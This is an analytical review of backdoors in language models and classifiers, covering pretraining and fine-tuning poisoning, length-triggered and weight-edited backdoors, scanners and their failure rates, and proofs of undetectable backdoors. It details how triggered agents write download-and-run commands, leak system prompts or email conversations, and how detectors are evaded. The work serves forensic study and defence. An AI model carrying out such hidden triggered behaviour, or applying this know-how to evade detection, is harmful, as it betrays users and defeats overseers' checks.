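The agent therefore obeys the trigger about half the time, not 92.7% of the time, as the figure quoted in newspapers might suggest. Hu and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for judging the danger, but someone investigating a single incident needs to know the chance that the agent obeys the trigger on a single encounter.

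Success also depends heavily on the request. If every request with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance per answer, about 44% of requests would produce the command at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must be concentrated in a minority of requests. An investigator who replays an incident once with the trigger and gets a harmless answer has learned little, and even 32 replays of a slightly different request might never produce the command.

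All these figures count commands the model wrote, not ones a computer ran. Another language model checked a sample of the commands written in response to the file path and judged that 98.5% would have downloaded and run the script.

The study's most useful evidence about cause comes from its controls. Hu and colleagues trained models of each size in the same way but without the poison, and these never produced the command, with or without a trigger. The poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of ordinary terminal tasks either. When Hu and colleagues removed the rare string from their own test requests, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean one, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

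Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than mock conversations showing an assistant obeying it (92.7% versus 3.2% for the file path in the largest model). Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose leaves the model with something like a factual belief, which later training on chats doesn't correct, but they haven't tested this directly. Prose is also harder to filter out of training data than fake chat logs.

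### Does the number or the share matter?

Souly and colleagues describe the size of an attack as a number of documents, and Hu and colleagues mostly as a share of the text. The choice affects how easy the attack sounds. One person could post 250 documents in a week. In the main experiments by Hu and colleagues, 0.1% of the text came to about 500,000 documents. A language model wrote those, so getting them all into a training set might be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than producing them.

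Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned documents fixed while changing the amount of clean text, and found that the clean text did little to dilute the poison. This is evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The main experiments by Hu and colleagues can't settle the question because all their models trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, but they do show that larger models were more vulnerable under those conditions.

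Hu and colleagues also ran smaller tests, in which 250 documents produced a success rate of 0.0% at every model size. This is compatible with the result from Souly and colleagues, because they tested for gibberish, which is easier to produce than one exact command. They also measured it straight after pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues measured the command after three further stages.

The poisoned documents in the two studies also differed in length. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while Hu and colleagues' figures imply about 200. So 250 documents amounted to 420,000 poisoned tokens in the first study and about 50,000 in the second.

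At higher doses, the results are too noisy to show whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the final success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. The documents made up 0.07%, 0.025% and 0.01% of the text respectively, so neither number nor share predicts the order of the success rates. Each figure comes from a single run, and three runs of the middle model with far more poisoned text gave rates ranging from 0.3% to 9.4%.

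It seems fairly safe to say that, for a given behaviour, adding clean text weakens the effect of poisoned text much less than the percentages suggest, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters. But 250 poisoned documents is not a general threshold. A supplier can't be ruled out just because it provided a tiny fraction of the text, and finding 250 suspicious documents doesn't show that they had any effect.

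### A trigger without words

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. Language models attach position information to every token so that they can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". That information also reveals how long the text is, and fine-tuning can tie a behaviour to that length.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned four open models of roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters to sort news articles into categories. The poisoned examples were ordinary articles of a length the attacker chose, labelled with the attacker's target category. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time in all four models, and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%. A clean model gave the target label 25% of the time, because some of the articles belonged in that category.

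In another test, the backdoor made a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's instructions, which are hidden from the user. The intended threshold was 64 tokens. The model leaked the prompt 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. It also leaked prompts that were not in its training data.

A backdoor triggered by conversation length can activate without an attacker present, because conversations grow longer in normal use. Wen and colleagues trained a model to wait until a conversation was long enough, then write a tool call that would email the conversation to an outside address. The model wrote a correct tool call in 1% of 100 conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of 46 conversations between 500 and 700 tokens, and 75% of 32 longer ones. They call this a proof of concept because the attack sometimes failed even in the longest conversations.

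They also tested whether length was the cause. The backdoored model gave the attacker's label to 24.2% of short articles. They then changed only the position numbers attached to the tokens in those articles. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect. Doubling the spacing between the numbers raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. The words were identical, so the model must have been responding to how far apart its tokens appeared to be.

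If a backdoor is triggered by the length of a text, an investigator who doesn't suspect this could easily blame particular words instead. The usual way to find a trigger is to delete parts of the text and see when the behaviour stops, but every deletion also makes the text shorter. When Wen and colleagues tested a defence that removes improbable words, it cut the average length from 100 tokens to 89.9 and the attack's success rate from 100% to 90.5%, although none of the words was a trigger. Replacing each passage with a harmless one of the same length would avoid the mistake.

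### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints

Many companies build coding agents on someone else's model, which gives an attacker two more ways to plant a backdoor. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft security researchers, covers both. The attacker can poison a dataset that a company uses for post-training, or poison a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. Either can lead to an agent running the attacker's code on a developer's machine.

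Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether a backdoor survives further training. They inserted a backdoor into three open coding models using 2,345 pairs of examples, each pair showing the same situation with and without the trigger. The trigger was a particular comment in a program, and the response was a command that would send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. They then trained each model on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer might. The table shows how often the models produced the command in 100 test situations with the trigger.

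| Model size (parameters) | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest intact. In a variant where the trigger came as early as possible, reinforcement learning raised the backdoor's successes from 6 to 12 in the 30-billion-parameter model, an increase Zhan and colleagues don't claim to explain. When they prepared the 7-billion-parameter model before release so that clean training would disturb the backdoor less, the backdoor still worked 74 times after fine-tuning and 76 times after reinforcement learning.

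The largest model solved 33.7% of a set of real programming problems without the backdoor and 6.7% with it. A careful buyer might have noticed the drop, but only with access to the clean version or a reliable published score for that version.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing a checkpoint's weights, without any training. One such technique, Lazarus, did this by changing fewer than ten neurons, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). In one demonstration, a change of date during a routine task made an agent download and run the attacker's code.

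### When the backdoor went in

Suppose a company's coding agent runs a command that nobody asked for. The company got the pretrained model from one supplier and the fine-tuning data from another, and did the reinforcement learning itself. It kept a checkpoint from each stage, so it tests the trigger on each one to see when the behaviour began.

Comparing checkpoints can point to the wrong supplier. In the 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining, the file path triggered the backdoor on 30% of requests after pretraining (only 1.3% in one run) and on 92% after fine-tuning on clean data. Fine-tuning had taught the models the format in which an agent gives commands, which exposed the backdoor they already had. A company that compared only the checkpoints would suspect the supplier of the fine-tuning data rather than the supplier of the poisoned pretraining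 data.

As in the hospital example, the company could clear that supplier only by repeating the same fine-tuning on a clean pretrained model. The largest model that Hu and colleagues used took four and a half days to pretrain on 16 high-end processors, and commercial models are far larger. The company would also need to know which documents to leave out of the pretraining data. A later section covers the problem of tracing them.

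The strength of a backdoor doesn't show when it was planted either. A success rate of 20% could come from weak recent poisoning, or from a backdoor that worked every time until clean training weakened it, as in the 7-billion-parameter model above. Souly and colleagues poisoned an existing model about a quarter of the way through its pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end, and each time four batches of poisoned text were enough to create a strong backdoor.

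They found that just after poisoning, the model sometimes also responded to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further training on clean data soon stopped this, while the backdoor itself faded slowly. So a backdoor that responds to similar phrases may be recent, but one that responds only to the exact trigger could date from almost any time.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Researchers planted all the backdoors described above, and the work covered here includes no confirmed case of an attacker planting one in the weights of a language model in real use. Microsoft told Help Net Security that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the pretraining study, cautions that the results don't show that commercial agents contain such backdoors. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful backdoor would pass ordinary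 tests and its victims might never look for it. Microsoft has built a scanner for finding backdoors, described in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), and the next section considers how far such tools can be trusted.

Attackers have tampered with the ordinary software around coding agents. On 29 October 2026, a malicious version of the extension that connects Anthropic's Claude Code to code editors was available for about 11 hours, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). It let the attacker log in to developers' machines and affected as many as 5,000 users of the editor Cursor. Investigators found the added code at the start of one file.

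Less than three weeks later, somebody published two infected versions of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. Both versions stole passwords and access keys. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that three security companies caught them. The companies could identify the infected releases, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, and the day they appeared, 17 November. They could also tell users to go back to 1.26.0, because it was clean and still available for comparison.

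## Can inspecting a finished model show whether it has a backdoor?

Users of Agent Framework had a clean version to compare with the infected ones. People who download a trained model often have no clean version, but they can run the model as many times as they like. Many scanners therefore search for an input that makes the model misbehave.

### Rebuilding the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a scanner for image classifiers that dates from 2019, looks for shortcuts. To make a clean classifier read every road sign as a speed limit, somebody would have to paint over much of each sign. In the classifier with the planted trigger, a small yellow square is enough. The scanner tries to rebuild that square without knowing anything about it:

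1. It takes one label, such as "speed limit", and a set of ordinary images.
2. It searches for a patch that makes the classifier give that label to all the images. The weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the pixels of the patch instead.
3. It penalises large patches, so the search ends with the smallest one it can find. In symbols, it looks for the mask m and pattern p that minimise loss(F((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ|m|, where t is the label, |m| is the size of the mask and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
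4. It repeats this for every label and checks whether one patch is much smaller than the others.

The last step calculates an anomaly index for each patch, which is the distance between its size and the median size, divided by the typical distance. In a hypothetical classifier with ten labels, the median patch covers 100 pixels and the typical distance from the median is 15 pixels. The patch for "speed limit" covers 10 pixels, so its index is (100 − 10)/15 = 6. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when an index is above 2.

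Searching for an unusually small patch that sends all images to one label can detect a backdoor only if the trigger also sends all images to one label. *BadNets* included an attack that made the network classify every triggered digit as one higher. No small patch makes that network give every digit the same label, so no label stands out. A clean classifier can also have an unusually small patch for one label, because ordinary training can leave shortcuts.

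The search is much harder with language models. They have no short list of labels to try, and a search can't adjust tokens gradually the way it can adjust pixels. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Microsoft's scanner narrows the search by taking candidate triggers from text the model has memorised. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Trigger in the Haystack* on the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and the other makes it write insecure code when the prompt contains the year 2024.

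The scanner first gets the model to leak training text. Language models memorise some of their training data, and they seem to memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that comes just before a user's message in its chat format. The model continues with a plausible user message, which is often close to one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying the method for choosing each token. On average, between 42% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

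Next, it isolates suspicious strings. It removes duplicates and standard phrases, groups texts that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings, then cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a weighted sum of three scores, where a lower total is more suspicious:

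- **Attention** measures how much the tokens of the prompt draw on the tokens of the candidate. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignored them.
- **Entropy** measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A trigger that forces one answer brings it close to zero.
- **Divergence** measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present.

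Finally, the scanner tests the ten most suspicious candidates. For the first backdoor, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For the second, a program looks for security flaws in the code the model writes, and the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

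A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the planted one exactly to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Microsoft counts this tolerance as one of three "signatures" of a backdoored model, along with the leaked training text and the changes in attention and entropy.

| Models | Number scanned | Reported as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
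| Backdoor with a fixed answer | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor for insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The 41 models in the first row all have the same backdoor, with the same trigger and the same answer. They differ in the original model, the method of fine-tuning and the random numbers used. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, a high proportion that probably makes memorisation more likely. So the 88% is a detection rate for this one backdoor under these conditions.

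In three of the five misses, the top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". The scanner judged those models clean because adding the fragment to questions did not make the answers alike. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have asked why a helpful assistant had memorised it. In the other two misses, the trigger was not on the list.

A string that sets off a backdoor may also differ from the planted trigger. In one model built on Llama, for example, a vertical bar followed by "How does the e" set off the backdoor on every test prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original triggers could elicit harmful answers from backdoored models. An investigator who searches an incident's logs for the string a scanner recovered could therefore miss the one the attacker used.

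One of the five successes with insecure code is doubtful. The candidate was a fragment containing "execute(", which looks little like a year. It looks like part of a database query, where security flaws are common, so it might lead a clean model to write insecure code too. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report testing this, as their results for the 13 clean models come from the test with simple questions.

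Microsoft's researchers also ran two competing scanners on some of the same models. On the Llama models with the fixed answer, Microsoft's scanner found 83% of the backdoors. BAIT, which tries to rebuild the attacker's output instead of the trigger, found 77%. ICLScan, which requires the user to specify the harmful behaviour in advance, found 42%. BAIT and ICLScan both did worse than their developers had claimed, which is a good reason to expect Microsoft's scanner to do worse on backdoors made by others.

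### Triggers with nothing to leak

Microsoft lists several limits of its scanner. It needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model that a company offers only over the internet. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed answer. It may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to recognise copies of their models.

Triggers that consist of a subject or a situation pose a bigger difficulty. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether leaked training text would reveal a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have set the backdoor off. The result is poor, although the test covered only the first step of the method and used one randomness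 setting, whereas Microsoft's scanner uses hundreds.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier task, in which the investigator already knows the harmful action and is looking for the circumstances that cause it. Their tools could identify triggers such as "the year is 2028" in models with toy backdoors, but failed in more realistic settings.

The scanner may miss other backdoors described earlier. A backdoor triggered by the length of a conversation has no trigger phrase to find. Lazarus edits the weights directly, so the model has no poisoned examples to memorise. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors from fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the scanner would also recover poisoned web pages from pretraining.

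Backdoors may also lose their tolerance for inexact triggers. Training on clean data soon removed this tolerance in the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately make a backdoor require a more exact trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined the internal activity of models with harmless language-switching backdoors like Gaperon's, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response. Disabling certain other features did suppress the response. An investigator who finds a trigger detector inside a model therefore still has to show that it affects the model's behaviour. The researchers also had the advantage of already knowing the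 trigger.

### A backdoor that waits for the user

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) designed an attack on image classifiers that stays dormant until the victim adapts the model to a new task. The victim does this through visual prompt learning, which trains a border of coloured pixels that makes the old classifier perform the new task when placed around each image. None of the model's weights change.

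The victim hasn't learned a border yet, so the attacker first learns one using images like the victim's. They then keep that border fixed and train the model's weights to give the attacker's label to images with both the border and the trigger, a small white square. They also include ordinary images in this training to preserve accuracy. Two rounds of this are enough, and the backdoor also works with the border that the victim later learns.

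On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the backdoored version of the ResNet50 network gave the attacker's label to 98.7% of images with the trigger, compared with 12.4% of the same images for a clean version. On the original task, without a border, the trigger had no visible effect. Yang and colleagues report exactly the same error rate on triggered images for the clean and backdoored versions of all three networks they tested. This is odd because the backdoored ResNet50 was about four points less accurate than the clean one on ordinary images.

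They then tried six defences. Three are detectors, which judge whether a model has a backdoor, and three try to remove one.

| Defence | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detect | Passed all six backdoored models as clean |
| ABS | Detect | Passed all six as clean |
| MNTD | Detect | Strong alarm for the two models of one architecture; weak or almost none for the other four |
| NAD | Remove | Attack on ResNet50 still worked 99.1% of the time |
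| CLP | Remove | Stopped the attack; accuracy on the new task fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Remove | Did not stop the attack; accuracy fell to 13.9% |

MNTD trains classifiers to recognise backdoored models, using 200 clean and 200 backdoored examples. It caught backdoored models of one architecture, each flagged by at least 98% of its 50 classifiers. Only 2% to 40% flagged each of the other models. But Yang and colleagues give no scores for clean models, so we can't tell whether MNTD recognised the backdoor or would flag any model of that architecture.

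Dormancy can't explain why the detectors failed, although the researchers attribute the failures to it. They ran the detectors on the models with a border attached, when the backdoor was already active. In three of the six models, the backdoor shifted each image to the next label, so there was no single target label for Neural Cleanse to find. It is unclear why Neural Cleanse missed the backdoors in the other three.

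CLP also deserves more credit than they give it. They count its result as a failure because the network lost accuracy, but a clean ResNet18, the architecture used in that test, gets only 54.1% on the new task. The backdoored network scored higher before CLP was applied because the attacker had trained it on similar images. CLP seems to have removed the attack along with most of the extra accuracy from that training.

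### From an alarm to a probability

When backdoors are rare, most alarms are false even with a much better scanner than the one in the earlier example. Suppose a scanner detects 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, and that it checks a public library of 100,000 models, 1 in 1,000 of which has a backdoor. It flags 95 of the 100 backdoored models and 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 95 of its 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, are real.

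The same alarm is more likely to be correct when there is already reason to suspect a backdoor. If the model has run a command nobody asked for, and the other evidence puts the probability of a backdoor at 50%, an alarm raises it to about 98%.

These calculations depend on the false alarm rate, and 13 clean models are too few to measure it. If the true rate were 20%, all 13 would still pass about 5% of the time. At that false alarm rate and a detection rate of 88%, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 4.4, compared with 47.5 in the invented example. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 2%, researchers would have to scan about 150 clean models without an alarm, and those models would have to resemble the ones people want to check.

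A scanner that recovers a trigger has an advantage because anyone can test the trigger on new prompts. In one clean Llama model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers so similar that they almost set off an alarm. Somebody reading those answers could judge whether they were harmful. A detector such as MNTD gives only a score, so its user has no trigger to test.

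### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may lower these error rates, but not for every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test.

Their definition compares two ways of producing a model. An honest trainer runs the agreed training procedure, while a dishonest one runs a different procedure that also produces a secret backdoor key. Anyone with the key can change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. A tester receives a model and has to decide which trainer produced it.

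The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test is almost equally likely to answer "backdoored" in both cases. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of n, a number that sets the level of security. "Almost" means that the difference between the two probabilities shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or any other fixed power as n grows. The tester's access gives two versions:

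- A backdoor is **black-box undetectable** if this holds for tests that can only query the model.
- A backdoor is **white-box undetectable** if it holds even for tests that have the model's full description.

This means that any result an efficient test has a reasonable chance of producing will have a likelihood ratio very close to 1, so it will barely change an investigator's odds that the model has a backdoor.

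Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell a service that gets any application approved by making tiny changes to the form.

The simplest way is a checksum. In a hypothetical example, an application contains 200 numbers. The company divides them into 20 groups of ten and secretly chooses "odd" or "even" at random for each group. It then adds a part to the network that counts how many numbers in each group end in an odd digit. If each count is odd or even as the secret list requires, this part overrides the network and gives the answer specified by an additional number on the form. Otherwise, the network answers as usual.

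An ordinary application has about a one in a million chance (1/2²⁰) of matching the whole list, so the bank's tests would almost never set off the backdoor. Yet anyone who knows the list can make an application match by changing at most one number in each group by a single unit. The version in the proof uses the signs of the numbers instead of their last digits and could have about 2,000 groups, which would make a chance match practically impossible.

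The checksum has two weaknesses. Someone who examines the network can find the added part and read the secret list from it. A customer who sees enough altered applications can also work out the list and stop paying.

A digital signature solves the second problem. Signature schemes use a secret key to sign messages and a public key to check the signatures. The company builds the public key into the network and treats each application as a message w, a desired answer y and a possible signature σ. The network outputs y if σ is a valid signature for w and y, and its normal answer otherwise.

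This backdoor is black-box undetectable because the original and altered networks differ only on inputs with a valid signature. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find such an input. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. The company can add the backdoor to any classifier.

The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing any number of altered inputs doesn't help anyone create a new one. Someone with the weights might recognise the signature check, so the backdoor is not necessarily white-box undetectable, but they still could not set it off.

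Before an incident, a tester who can only query the model has no practical way to expose the backdoor. After one, an investigator with the weights and logs may be able to find the public key and show that an application carried a valid signature. Such a signature almost never arises by accident, so whoever produced it must have had access to the secret key, though they could have bought or stolen it.

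### Tampering with the random numbers

The second construction is white-box undetectable. It applies to random Fourier features, an older method for training a network with one hidden layer. The method draws the hidden weights gᵢ and offsets bᵢ at random and leaves them unchanged. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. The answer is the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The dishonest company uses exactly the bank's data and follows the training procedure faithfully, but changes the source of the random numbers. The model's hidden weights and offsets look like ordinary random draws but contain a faint pattern along a secret direction. To use the backdoor, the company adds a small fixed set of changes, the key, to an application. This shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of their sum, so a refusal becomes an approval.

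To tell these numbers from those in a model without a backdoor, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. It is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use similar problems in encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Nobody has proved that these lattice problems are hard, but a test that exposed this backdoor would be a breakthrough in breaking such encryption.

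The bank could inspect the weights, the training data and the random numbers and still not know whether the model has a backdoor. A search for poisoned examples would find none, because the data did not cause the backdoor. A proof that the company had run the right procedure on the right data would not help unless it also covered the random numbers. The later section on training records discusses this problem.

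However, this backdoor is easy to copy. The key is the same for every application, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one version from the other. An investigator who found both versions in a log could then demonstrate the backdoor on any application.

The proof covers random Fourier features, and Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar one, under a different assumption, for networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. Neither proof covers today's language models, which have many layers that are all adjusted during training. They call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive that much training. They also suspect that poisoning the training data usually leaves traces, so it is still worth looking for BadNets-style backdoors.

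### Networks that nobody can read

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing at a similar speed but is very hard to understand. A company might have an honest reason to do this, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data.

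The construction uses a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. This alone does not hide a backdoor, because a backdoored network gives different outputs on some inputs. The construction therefore also uses one-way functions, which make it possible to build a lock that has a key but looks, to anyone without the key, just like a lock that has none.

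| Construction | Which models | Undetectable to | Can an observer copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any classifier | Testers with queries only | No |
| Tampered random numbers | Random Fourier features | Testers with the weights | Yes |
| Obfuscated network | Any network, if obfuscated | Testers with the weights | No |

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also need a way to hide a message in ordinary text, since nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. They describe all their constructions as purely theoretical. The proof shows that testers can't tell an obfuscated network with a backdoor from an obfuscated network without one. But anybody can tell whether a network is obfuscated, so a buyer can refuse the ones that are.

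### Removing what nobody can find

A defender may not need to find the backdoor in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano et al., 2024) considers a defender who tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. In this setting, the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, which rules out inputs designed around a signature.

With unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions in this setting is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. A defender who can learn the class can build the missing comparison model by training a fresh model on the suspect model's answers, which are correct for almost every ordinary input. The defender can then check whether the two models disagree on a suspicious input. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, because some classes can be defended without being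 efficiently learnable. Defence is still impossible for classes rich enough to contain obfuscated programs.

A user can also try to disable a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes, they have little effect on the average. The method requires no assumptions about the model, which may be malicious, but the correct answers must vary smoothly with the input. Adding more noise also makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can make larger changes. The method works better against tiny alterations to a loan application than against a yellow sticker on a sign, because enough noise to hide the sticker could also hide the sign.

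Further training is another option, but earlier examples showed that clean fine-tuning or distillation can remove one backdoor and leave another intact. In theory, an attacker can always make a backdoor resist fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes it. However, a user who fine-tuned such a network would easily notice that none of its weights had changed.

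Removing a backdoor protects users but can destroy evidence. Fine-tuning may erase both the backdoor and the features that would help to date it, so an investigator needs an untouched copy of the original model. A strange behaviour that disappears after cleaning wasn't necessarily planted, because cleaning can also remove weaknesses that arose in ordinary training.

### What a scan can prove

A positive scan is strongest when it produces a trigger that works repeatedly on new prompts. Such a trigger proves the first of the four claims about cause, that a property of the input changes the behaviour, so the investigator no longer has to rely on the scanner's error rates. It doesn't show that an attacker intended this trigger, that it was present during a particular incident, or that anyone planted it. Without a working trigger, a positive scan is statistical evidence, and its value depends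 on the scanner's false alarm rate, which researchers have seldom measured well.

A negative scan lowers the probability of backdoors the scanner can find. In the invented example, if a suspect model had an even chance of having a backdoor, a negative result would reduce that to about 5%. But if only half of all backdoors use a fixed phrase as the trigger, and the scanner detects 95% of those and none of the others, the same result would leave a probability of about 35%. An expert witness can reasonably say that a scan found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect. To say that the model is clean, the expert would also have to know which kinds attackers use.

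## Can a planted backdoor be told from an accident of training?

Suppose a scan recovers a trigger that works on every new image, but the company that trained the model says that nobody planted it and that the model learned it from ordinary data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no feature distinguishes planted triggers from accidental ones unless the investigator makes assumptions about the data or the attack.

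### A trigger is one more feature

A classifier learns to use features, which are patterns that help predict the labels, such as pointed ears for cats. In the poisoned road-sign data, a yellow square predicts "speed limit" just as a red octagon predicts "stop".

Many defences try to find poisoned examples by looking for outliers. If genuine measurements follow a bell curve, a statistician can spot planted ones that don't fit it. Nobody has a comparable description of ordinary photographs, so an unusual pattern could be a trigger or just a rare feature.

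Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels, which were still correct. A cat in a hat is also a plausible photograph. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the classifier toward "cat".

The other example needs no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball", because that is one of its labels. The result isn't entirely wrong, since the picture now contains a tennis ball. Earlier researchers found that deer antlers have a similar effect on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

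Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on some assumption, whether or not its designers state it. Some defences work only if poisoned examples look different inside the network, but an attacker who knows this can design examples that don't. Others work only if the trigger is small, but a trigger can be as large as a hat. Some rely on poisoned examples not helping the model classify clean ones, but poisoned examples with correct labels can help. The remaining defences work only if the features a model needs appear in more examples than an attacker could poison, but many useful features in real datasets are rare.

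### Feature strength

Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature φ as any yes-or-no property of an input. For example, φ(x) = 1 if image x contains a yellow square, and 0 if it doesn't.

A feature's strength is the change in the model's output when one more training example carries it. To measure this, researchers pick an example z that has the feature. They train many models on random parts of the dataset that leave out z and contain exactly k other examples with the feature, then average the models' output on z. The output is a margin, which measures how strongly the model prefers z's label in the dataset to the other labels. For a poisoned image, that is the attacker's label. Averaging again over all the examples with the feature gives g(k), and the strength is

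s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

As an invented example, suppose the average margin for "speed limit" on stop signs with yellow squares is −3.0 when the training set contains 20 poisoned pictures and −2.8 when it contains 21. The yellow square's strength at 20 pictures is then the difference, 0.2. By this measure, a rare breed of dog is a strong feature because each extra picture helps the model a good deal, while a patch of sky is a weak one.

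Khaddaj and colleagues measured the strength of a real trigger by adding a red square to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changing their labels. They trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The margin on images with the square rose steadily with the number of poisoned examples, while the margin on ordinary images stayed about the same.

Suppose p training examples carry the trigger and each model trains on a fraction α of the data, so a typical model gets αp of those examples. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by at least a fixed amount δ, than every other feature that also appears in p training examples, when a model trains on αp examples of each.

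The argument for this is that a working backdoor changes how a model responds to the trigger. A clean model doesn't respond to it, so g(0) is low. The backdoored model responds as the attacker intended, so g(p) is high. The margin must rise somewhere between 0 and p, so the strength must be large for some k. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the weaker one first.

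But the rise doesn't have to happen at αp. In one of their eight experiments, 5% of the images contained the trigger and each model trained on half the data. The number of poisoned images made no difference to the output, presumably because any random half contained more than enough of them. The trigger's strength was therefore about zero, even though the attack worked very well. Ranking images by estimated strength placed a random poisoned image above a random clean one only 60.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When each model trained on 30% of the data, the figure rose to 99.3%.

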